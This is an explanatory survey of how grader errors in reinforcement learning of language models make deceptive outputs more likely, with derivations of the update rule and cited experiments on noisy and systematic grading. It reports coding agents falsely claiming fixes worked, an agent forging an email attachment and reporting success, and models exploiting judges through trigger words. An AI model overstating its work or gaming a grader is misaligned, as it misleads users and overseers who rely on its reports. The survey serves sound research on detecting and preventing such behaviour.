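# Which kinds of grader error make reinforcement learning select for deceptive outputs

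## How a grader's score changes what a model does

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to write by predicting text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes training on human preferences from training on "verifiable rewards", where a program checks the answer. In both cases, the model learns from the grader's numerical score.

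The grader may be a person, a model that predicts people's preferences, a second language model acting as judge, or an automatic test. All of them make mistakes. Some mistakes only waste training effort, but others reward outputs that mislead the grader. Because reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, these mistakes make misleading outputs more likely.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a database with missing tables. The assistant edits the code, restarts the server and gets the same error. It can then report that the fix failed or that the fix works. The grader reads the report but never restarts the server.

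Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a real session much like this one in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. After a user reported missing-table errors, the agent added setup calls and wrote that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The setup routine was discarding every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment, and the agent found this out only after the user complained. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of a random sample of 435 work reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn when challenged and found that 69.3% overstated success.

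Errors in agents' reports seem to consistently overstate what the agents completed. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine final reports that the record did not support claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

### The training loop

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every output it could write. This probability distribution is called the policy, and training changes the probabilities. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps.

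1. The trainer runs the same prompt through the model several times and collects a group of outputs. Generation is partly random, so a group of eight reports on the failed database fix might contain six admissions of failure and two claims of success.
2. The grader scores each output, often with a plain 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. The trainer subtracts a baseline, usually the group's average score. What remains is the output's advantage.
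4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Methods of this type are called policy gradient methods. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular output makes the updates less erratic but leaves the average update unchanged. A grader that added ten points to every report would therefore not change what the model learns on average, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt affect the average update.

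Older methods trained a second large model to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the group's average score instead. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how much they differ. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation is called group normalisation. If every output in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero, and so is the update.

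### Graders and their two errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts automatic graders by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and match it against a key. Execution-based checkers run the output, for instance by putting a program through a set of tests. Model-based graders are language models that judge the output. Training on human preferences adds two more kinds of grader, people and reward models. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

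A grader that sorts outputs into right and wrong can err in two ways. A false positive rewards a wrong output, as when the grader accepts a database fix that does not work. A false negative refuses reward to a right one, as when it rejects a fix that does. (The rate at which a grader accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones is Youden's index.)

The mix of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers varies widely between graders. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Program tests tend to accept too many programs. The original tests of one coding benchmark passed 15.30% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of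 such samples turned out to be wrong on inspection.

If a grader scores only whether a fix works, it is correct to give an honest report of failure zero. But a false claim of success then needs only a score above zero to beat the honest report.

### What makes an output deceptive

A deceptive output is one that earns reward by leading the grader to believe something false, whether or not the model intends this. For a test script, "believe" means only that the script records a pass.

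Defining deception by its effect is well established. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) calls a system deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, and does not require that false beliefs be the system's goal. A 2025 survey with the same main title also sets intention aside and defines deception by whether a signal induces false beliefs that benefit its sender.

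In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against inferring a mind from deceptive behaviour, using the example of a machine that acts on two coin flips. The first determines whether it trades on insider information, and the second whether it would admit the trade. The machine trades and hides the trade a quarter of the time, but nothing in it selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

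Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model's output conceals a fact or discloses it, and a trainer shifts the coin's bias toward whichever side a grader has just scored well. If the grader scores concealment higher, the coin will come to land on concealment nearly every time, even though it has no intentions. A theory of what training selects for doesn't need to refer to intentions, because the update rule has no access to them.

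Defining deception by its effect makes it harder to separate from an honest mistake, which can also leave a grader with a false belief. The usual test is to compare the report with the evidence available when the model wrote it. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to agents working in simulated everyday applications. Its auditor keeps tool results in time order, so the outcome of code run in one turn counts as known only from the next turn. If the database assistant had restarted the server, watched the tables load and reported a working fix, its report would be an honest mistake even if a fault surfaced a week later. But the assistant had just seen the error return, so its report can't be excused that way.

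True sentences can deceive too. In one trace from *DecepEval* (2026), a coding agent noted that it had changed no files and that the visible tests did not exercise the part it was supposed to change. Its final report then said "All tests passing", which was true of the visible tests, and declared the task complete. *DecepEval* faults the agent for not reporting that it had left out the change, but not for later failing hidden tests it could not see.

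Some cases can't be classified by cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes one in which an agent announced a full review with 10 of 10 tasks in place. The user then hit an error about a missing database column, and the cause is coded "Cannot Determine".

Zhang and colleagues do not count an honest admission of failure as deception, because it leaves the grader with a true belief about the bad work. The grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise exempt open refusals to disclose something, as well as mistakes and miscalculations, and they require evidence of an attempt to mislead. This is a sensible standard for accusing a model of lying, but it has less bearing on training, since a mistake that fools the grader gets the same reward as a deception that does, and the update reinforces both.

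### The two-output law

The simplest useful model of how fast a rewarded deception grows allows the assistant only two reports on the failed fix. It claims success with probability *p* and admits failure with probability 1 − *p*. Let R_d be the average reward for claiming success and R_h the average reward for admitting failure. The reward gap is D = R_d − R_h.

A language model does not store *p* directly. It computes a score *z*, the logit, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

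p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training changes the logit *z*. The probability is 50% when *z* is zero, approaches 0% as *z* goes far below zero, and approaches 100% as *z* goes far above it.

Policy gradient pushes *z* in the direction that makes a sampled output more likely, multiplied by that output's advantage. Calculus gives the two directions. A small increase in *z* raises the logarithm of the claim's probability at rate 1 − p, and lowers the logarithm of the admission's probability at rate p. Now weight each output by how often the model produces it and by its reward above a baseline b:

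average push on z = p(1 − p)(R_d − b) − (1 − p)p(R_h − b) = p(1 − p)D

The baseline cancels, as it should. One conversion remains, from movement in *z* to movement in *p*. The slope of the curve that turns *z* into *p* is again p(1 − p), so the factor appears a second time. Writing η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *t* for training time:

dp/dt = η × [p(1 − p)]² × D

Rad and colleagues derive an equation of this form for right and wrong solutions, and the algebra is the same for any pair of outputs. The learning rate is positive, and so is the squared term as long as the model sometimes produces each report, so the sign of D determines the direction of change. False claims of success become more common if they score higher on average than admissions of failure, and rarer if they score lower. The direction doesn't depend on how often the model deceives at the start.

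The speed depends heavily on *p*. The squared term is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.0625, and is about 640 times smaller at *p* = 0.01. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) comes from sampling, because the trainer can compare the two reports only if both are sampled. The other comes from the shape of the curve, which flattens near its ends, so a given change in *z* barely changes *p* there.

The square on p(1 − p) should not be given much weight, because it depends on the optimiser. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that plain gradient ascent closely resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory but does not exactly match it. The replicator equation has a single factor of p(1 − p), and a variant called natural gradient ascent reproduces it exactly. Giving each report its own logit, as Rad and colleagues do in a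 more general version, doubles the speed. They also show that clipping, a common limit on how far one update may move a probability, does not change the leading term when steps are small. None of these choices changes the sign of the update.

The law gives only the direction of change at a given moment, for one prompt and one pair of outputs. A real model has many possible outputs, and its parameters are shared across prompts, so learning on one prompt affects others. D can also drift during training.

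### One update in numbers

In an example group of eight reports on the failed database fix, two claim success and six admit failure, so the starting rate of deception is p = 0.25. This happens to be close to the 24.84% that Zhang and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure, though in the same benchmark Claude Opus 5 produced no deceptive reports in 472 judged runs. The grader accepts both false claims and gives each a score of 1. It gives each admission a 0, so D = 1.

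The average score is 0.25. Each false claim has an advantage of +0.75 and each admission −0.25. A false claim pushes *z* by 0.75 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.5625. An admission pushes it by −0.25 × (−0.25) = 0.0625, which is also upward, since making admissions less likely makes claims more likely. The average over the eight reports is

(2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875

With a learning rate of 1, chosen to make the change visible, *z* rises from −1.099 to −0.911 and *p* rises from 25% to 28.7%. The law predicts 28.5%, slightly less, because it describes infinitely small steps. If the grader had instead recognized both claims as false and rewarded the six admissions, D would be −1, the push would be −0.1875, and *p* would fall to 21.7%.

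Group normalisation divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. For the same eight reports, σ is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58, and the push on *z* grows from 0.1875 to 0.433. One update raises *p* from 25% to 33.9%.

The push now equals σ itself, and this is no accident. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G outputs receive reward, the size of the normalised update is exactly √(k(G − k))/G, in units of the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded outputs. Without the division the size is σ². In the law, normalisation replaces D with D/σ:

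dp/dt = η × [p(1 − p)]² × D/σ

Since σ is positive whenever scores differ, dividing by it again leaves the direction of the push unchanged. For scores of 0 and 1, σ never exceeds one half, so the division at least doubles the push, and it has the largest effect when nearly all outputs in a group get the same score. According to the arithmetic in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when only one output in a group is rewarded, leaving out the division shrinks its advantage nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Lambert notes that this amplification is appealing for hard problems, where a model can learn a lot from one right answer among many wrong ones. If the one rewarded output is instead a false claim that fooled the grader, the formula amplifies it by the same amount.

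Training can reinforce a false claim of success only if at least one of the sampled reports makes it. When all eight reports in a group admit failure and get the same score, the standard deviation of the scores (σ) is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model starts out making the claim in 5% of its reports, this happens in about two out of three groups.

### What a KL penalty changes

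Many training runs penalize the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. This KL penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. According to Lambert, many developers who train on verifiable rewards have since stopped using one.

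In the two-output model the effect of the brake is easy to work out. If z₀ is the starting logit and β the penalty's coefficient, the push on *z* (without group normalisation) becomes

p(1 − p) × [D − β(z − z₀)]

At the start, z equals z₀ and the penalty term is zero, so z first moves in the direction given by the sign of D, as before. The penalty grows as the policy drifts, until the two terms balance at z = z₀ + D/β, where the odds of a false claim are the starting odds multiplied by e^(D/β). This is the two-output case of a general result that Lambert derives for the best policy under a KL penalty.

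A KL penalty limits how far a rewarded deception can spread, but any positive D still leaves deception above its starting rate. With D = 1 and a heavy coefficient of 0.5, false claims would rise from 25% to about 71%. With a coefficient of 0.04, the multiplier is e²⁵, or roughly 70 billion, so the penalty has almost no effect. It has more effect when D is smaller.

### Where the reward gap comes from

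The outcome therefore depends on D. In the database case, suppose the grader accepts a false claim of success with probability *a* and gives an honest report of failure an average score of *h*. Then D = a − h. If the grader gives credit only for finished work, *h* is 0, and even a modest *a* of 0.3 gives D = 0.3. If *h* is 0.5 instead, the same *a* gives D = −0.2.

Two runs in *AgentDecept* provide an observed example of a positive gap. The task was to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. The other wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that the printable label was on its way. The second agent got the higher task-completion score. If that score had been a training reward, the update would have favoured the forgery.

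But many grader errors don't involve forged labels or false reports. Graders misread formats, reject good answers and pass bad ones more or less by chance. Which of these errors make D positive?

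## Random grading errors

A grading error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right. For example, a checker might reject 10% of right answers (false negatives) and accept 10% of wrong ones (false positives), regardless of their wording or topic. Training can still work when both kinds of error are common.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a perfect grader would score right outputs 1 and wrong outputs 0, and call this score the true reward. The actual grader accepts wrong outputs at the false-positive rate, FP, and rejects right ones at the false-negative rate, FN. A wrong output then earns FP on average, and a right one earns 1 − FN. One formula covers both:

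average reward = FP + (1 − FN − FP) × true reward

Setting the true reward to 0 leaves FP, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − FN. The term in brackets is Youden's index, J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

Every output's expected score includes the constant FP, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves J times the advantage that a perfect grader would have given. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors multiply the average update by exactly J when the trainer subtracts the average score but does not divide by the standard deviation.

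If a grader rejects 10% of right outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Right outputs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. If the model solves a problem half the time, the average score is 0.5, so right outputs have an average advantage of +0.4 and wrong ones have −0.4. A perfect grader would have given +0.5 and −0.5, so the update points the same way and is 80% as large.

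Group normalisation changes the size again, because noise also alters the spread of the scores. The factor becomes J multiplied by the clean standard deviation and divided by the noisy one, so it always has the same sign as J. At 50% accuracy both standard deviations are 0.5 and the factor is still 0.8. At 10% accuracy the clean standard deviation is 0.3 and the noisy one is 0.384, so the factor drops to about 0.63.

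### Learning, drift and reversal

Putting the shrunken reward gap into the two-output law gives the speed at which wrong outputs spread or die out. If *w* is the share of wrong outputs and σ the standard deviation of the noisy scores, then

dw/dt = −η × [w(1 − w)]² × J/σ

Rad and colleagues derive three regimes from this equation. When J is above 0, wrong outputs die out. When J is 0, the policy has no expected drift in either direction, but random sampling still moves it, less so with larger groups. When J is below 0, wrong outputs take over. They describe the first regime as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

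The slowdown can be worse near the end. With no false negatives, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so ten times more training cuts it a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold if there are any false negatives. When nearly every output is right and the grader accepts all the right ones, the scores barely vary, so dividing by σ greatly amplifies the penalty on the few wrong outputs left. Random rejections keep the scores varied, which stops the amplification from growing.

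To test the regimes, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates and set the KL penalty to zero. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting, the model solved these shares of unseen problems at the first attempt:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved | Change from start (points) |
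|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes where the equation predicts. The speed fits the equation less well, since a J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the time that a J of 0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer outputs, which hit the length limit and scored zero even when they were on the right track. That would push J down further. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment is compatible with the "rate, not fate" claim that they eventually reach the same endpoint, but doesn't demonstrate it.

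### How much noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much more noise in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of these, they reversed the grader, so every right answer scored 0 and every wrong answer scored 1. With 40% of problems reversed, J is only 0.2, yet the model peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean grading. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

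However, this comparison makes the noisy grader look better than it is. The model started at about 5%, and Lv and colleagues also got it to a peak of 70.21% by rewarding stock phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, so most of the improvement required no information about correctness. Clean grading scored 5.6 points higher than rewarding phrases did, while the run with 40% reversals scored only 1.8 points higher.

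Results on programming problems are similar at lower noise levels. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of outputs. Late in training, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0 when they reversed up to 20% of groups. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. They evaluated on only 90 problems, and their confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than the clean run.

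El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses for some models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% with clean grading and 69.40% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, it reached 48.38%. On harder problems, with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.24% to 24.87%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. J was 0.3 for both models, so J alone can't predict how much a model will lose.

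### Where the tolerance runs out

The claim that random errors leave the endpoint unchanged assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty of coefficient β, a reward gap of D moves the log-odds by D/β in the two-output model, and random errors reduce that to J × D/β. If a model starts at 50% accuracy with a heavy β of 0.5 and no group normalisation, a perfect grader would raise its accuracy to 88% and a grader with a J of 0.8 would raise it to 83%, however long training lasts. With the lighter coefficient of 0.04, both endpoints are close to 100%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove in general that noise lowers the endpoint under a KL penalty.

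Their remedy is to estimate the two error rates on a labelled sample, subtract FP from each score and divide by J. The trainer already subtracts the group average, so subtracting FP has no effect, and dividing by J only enlarges the reward relative to the KL penalty. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel that enlargement, so they replace that divisor. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 69.40% to 71.17% and Llama-3.2-1B from 59.84% to 71.04%. The Llama result is above the 65.69% that clean grading achieved. Undoing the noise could not by itself beat a noiseless grader, so some of that gain must have another source.

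In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computing power can make up for grading errors. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with error rates from 0% to 50% and with 8, 16 or 32 outputs per prompt. More outputs helped, but with the same amount of computing, more accurate graders generally still gave better results. Extra computing made up for the errors when the difference in computing was large enough. For the larger model, training with 64 outputs per prompt and a grader that wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect outputs and wrongly rejected 30% of correct ones worked better than training with four outputs and a perfect grader. The experiment is not a direct test of "rate, not fate", which is a prediction about longer training, because it varied the number of outputs within a single pass through the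 data and used a small KL penalty. However, Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that learning had flattened well before the pass ended.

The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single outputs. Plesner and colleagues found that errors on single outputs lowered final performance more. With 10% noise on whole groups, Qwen3 8B finished at 88.3, almost level with the clean run's 88.4. With the same rate of noise on individual outputs, it finished at 86.3. For a second model, GLM4 9B, the scores were 89.5 and 83.5. Most of these settings had only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had reversed whole questions because they expected errors on individual outputs to have little effect on final performance.

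Group normalisation is a likely explanation. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are right. If the grader reverses its verdict on the whole group, all eight score 0 and there is no update, just as with clean grading. If each output has its own 10% chance of being rejected, the grader rejects at least one of the eight 57% of the time. When it rejects exactly one, that output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, although all eight are right. Over many groups these errors cancel out, because every right output is equally likely to be rejected, but in a limited run they make the updates noisier.

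Random grading errors hurt weak models most. If a model solves 1% of its problems and the grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, the grader rewards eleven wrong outputs for every right one. The average update still favours right outputs, but estimating that average takes many samples. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi reported that it collapsed when 30% of grades were reversed, where J is 0.4 and learning should in theory only slow down. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) traces such differences to what models learned before reinforcement learning. After further pretraining on mathematical text, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

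### When a "noisy" dataset isn't random

Some strong claims that reinforcement learning tolerates grading errors come from experiments with wrong answer keys. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.6 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct labels and 21.2 points when only incorrect answers earned reward. Other popular open models did not show the same gains.

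Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a random 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to match two ways of writing the same answer. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with incorrect labels. A model trained on those problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

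Zhu and Kang are right that the original dataset was contaminated, but their cleaned version doesn't test random errors, because its wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes. On a question with such a key, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that the model already tends to give, so J for that question is negative. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on clean ones. Averaging error rates over a dataset hides this, because training on a question with a J of −0.3 reinforces the wrong answer even if the average J is high. Gupta and Joshi also attribute much of the apparent conflict in the literature to the difference between random flips and labels that follow the model's own errors.

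Zhu and Kang also object that randomly flipped verdicts don't represent practice well, since most automatic checkers are deterministic and repeat the same mistake on the same answer. This criticism of the experiments by Lv and colleagues is fair. The 150 steps they report covered at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so a wrong verdict had little chance to repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up and say that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

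Human errors in answer keys persist in this way. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

### Which error costs more

In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded that false negatives do more harm. Group normalisation can explain much of the disagreement.

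The push towards right outputs is proportional to J/σ, so for a given J it is weakest when σ is largest, which happens when the grader accepts half of all outputs. If a model is mostly wrong, false positives bring the acceptance rate closer to one half, which raises σ and weakens the push. False negatives move the rate further from one half, which lowers σ, so dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. If the model is mostly right, false negatives weaken the push more than false positives do, for the same reason. At 50% accuracy, the two errors weaken it equally.

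Rad and colleagues' model began at 12.8% accuracy, where the formula predicts that false positives hinder learning more than false negatives do. At a J of 0.3, the grader with only false negatives accepted about 4% of outputs at the start, and the grader with only false positives accepted 74%. For very large groups, the formula gives a push 2.3 times as strong in the first setting as in the second. In the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the ratio is only about 1.25, because nearly three-quarters of the groups in the first setting would contain no accepted output and so contribute nothing to learning. False negatives slow the last stretch of training, so Rad and colleagues' result about late training is evidence against the claim that false positives do more harm, though they cite it as support.

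There is little evidence that false negatives do more harm than false positives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Taken literally, it predicts that 50% false negatives alone would raise accuracy 2.6 points above that of a perfect grader, and that 50% false positives alone would raise it 4.9 points. A curve that predicts higher accuracy from a bad grader than from a perfect one is a weak basis for ranking errors, especially with one run per setting. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model the order reverses, with predicted losses of 14 points from false positives and 10 from false negatives. With a perfect grader and 16 outputs per prompt, the fitted accuracy is about 65% for the larger model and 46% for the smaller. These fall on either side of 50%, and the more harmful error for each model matches the formula's prediction.

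Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but swapping the rates has no effect in their design, so the results can't be used to rank the two errors. For each group, they decided at random whether to accept all the wrong outputs, and separately whether to reject all the right ones. If only one of these happens, every output in the group gets the same score and the group produces no update, whichever error it was.

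### Admitting failure or bluffing

The experiments so far compare right outputs with wrong ones. Deception involves a choice between two wrong outputs, such as the database assistant's false claim of success and its admission that the fix failed. Both outputs have a true reward of 0 because the fix doesn't work in either case.

If the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the fix works, the grader accepts the admission and the bluff equally often. Each earns FP on average, so the reward gap D is FP − FP = 0, and random errors favour neither report, however common they are. The artificial flips used by Rad and colleagues have this property, so they would have turned an output that admitted failure into a pass exactly as often as a program that failed its tests.

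Bluffs can still become a larger share of the failures for a reason unrelated to grading errors. When some outputs in a group are right, training makes all the failing ones less likely. In the version of Rad and colleagues' model that gives each output its own logit, the more common failing outputs lose probability proportionally faster, so the shares of bluffs and admissions drift towards equality while both become rarer. The drift comes from the optimiser and would occur even with a perfect grader. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of bluffs to admissions would stay fixed.

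However, many graders can't reward an admission of failure by mistake. An answer checker looks for an answer that matches the key, so an output that says "I could not solve this" always scores 0, while a wrong answer has some chance of being marked correct. In the setup used by Plesner and colleagues, an output without a block of code scores −0.25, and the noise never changes that score. A program that fails every test scores 0 under clean grading and 0.1 on average with 10% reversals. With those reversals, a model that admitted failure instead of writing code would score 0.35 less on average than one that submitted a failing program.

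If a grader sometimes wrongly passes bluffs but always scores admissions of failure 0, its errors are not random between the two outputs. Bluffing then scores higher on average, by an amount equal to the false-positive rate for bluffs. This holds even if the grader accepts bluffs purely by chance and the model cannot influence which ones pass.

A group of eight reports on a failed fix again contains two bluffs and six admissions, and the grader accepts 10% of bluffs. In 81% of such groups it rejects both bluffs, so all eight reports score 0 and the model learns nothing. In 18% it accepts one bluff. With group normalisation, that bluff gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven reports each get −0.38. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the probability of bluffing from 25% to 30.7%. In the remaining 1% it accepts both bluffs, and the rise is larger. No group lowers the probability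 of bluffing, because no admission scores above a bluff.

When a model can't do a task, its incentive to bluff rather than admit failure depends on the grader's false positive rate, not on J. El Mansouri and colleagues measured a reward model for code that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of right ones. Its J is about 0.24, enough to teach a model to prefer right programs to wrong ones. But if the errors strike at random and an admission scores 0, a wrong program would earn 0.53 more on average than an admission. A reward model for mathematics accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, so under the same conditions a wrong answer would earn only 0.02 more. Its many false negatives wouldn't affect that difference, because a model that can't do the task gives no right answers to reject.

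Successful work limits the effect because a working fix earns 1 − FN on average, far more than a bluff, and each success raises the group's average score. With 10% errors each way, a bluff has a positive average advantage only while the group's average is below 0.1. Once successes lift the average above that, training discourages bluffs, although it discourages admissions even more. On tasks the model never solves, no successes raise the average, and bluffs still score higher than admissions on average unless the scoring rule gives some credit for "I don't know". Rewording a bluff can't raise its average score if the grader accepts bluffs purely at random, but it can if the grader's errors depend on something the model can learn to put into its output.

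## Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Many graders make the same mistake whenever an output has a certain feature. For example, a checker may reject every right answer in an unusual format, and a language-model judge may accept wrong answers written in a certain style. These errors are systematic, meaning their probability depends on something in the prompt or output other than whether the output is right. If the model can produce the feature, training can make it more common. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

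### Why a measured error rate goes out of date

The false-positive rate stays the same throughout training if errors are random, but depends on what the model currently writes if they are systematic. Suppose the grader of the database reports accepts every report that describes a test run and makes no other mistakes. Before training, 5% of the reports on failed fixes describe a test run, so the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which is excellent. But each of those reports scores 1, while an admission of failure scores 0. If training raises the share of failed-fix reports that describe a test run to 90%, the false-positive rate rises to 90% and J falls to 0.10, even though the grader hasn't changed.

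Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar shift with language-model judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models rechecked the answers without affecting the reward. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of the judge's verdicts were false acceptances. Among the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, the share that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

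Some of that rise could occur without exploitation, because a model may satisfy the easy criteria early and leave only the doubtful ones for later. But a stronger judge, whose false acceptances made up 4.8% of its medical verdicts, showed no upward trend. Training made the weaker judge's mistakes more frequent but produced no new types. Throughout, that judge gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for content that an answer only implied, and for being roughly on topic.

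As a precaution, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the grader with many generated inputs before training starts. This can find triggers that the untrained model rarely produces, but it can't rule out triggers among inputs it doesn't try.

Measuring the grader again on the model's current outputs can also mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied checkers that each test one of several requirements. Once a model has learned to meet a requirement, its remaining failures have other causes, which the checker for that requirement isn't meant to detect. In one experiment on school math problems, a format checker's score for separating successes from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, even though it still recognized badly formatted answers with an accuracy of 0.995.

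### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors by adding them to a perfect grader. The task was arithmetic with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could track true accuracy while the faulty grader set the reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four outputs per question. No question came up twice, so the models could gain only from grading mistakes that a general habit would trigger across many questions.

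Egashira and colleagues chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with perfect grading. They then tested the trained models on 500 new questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
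| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

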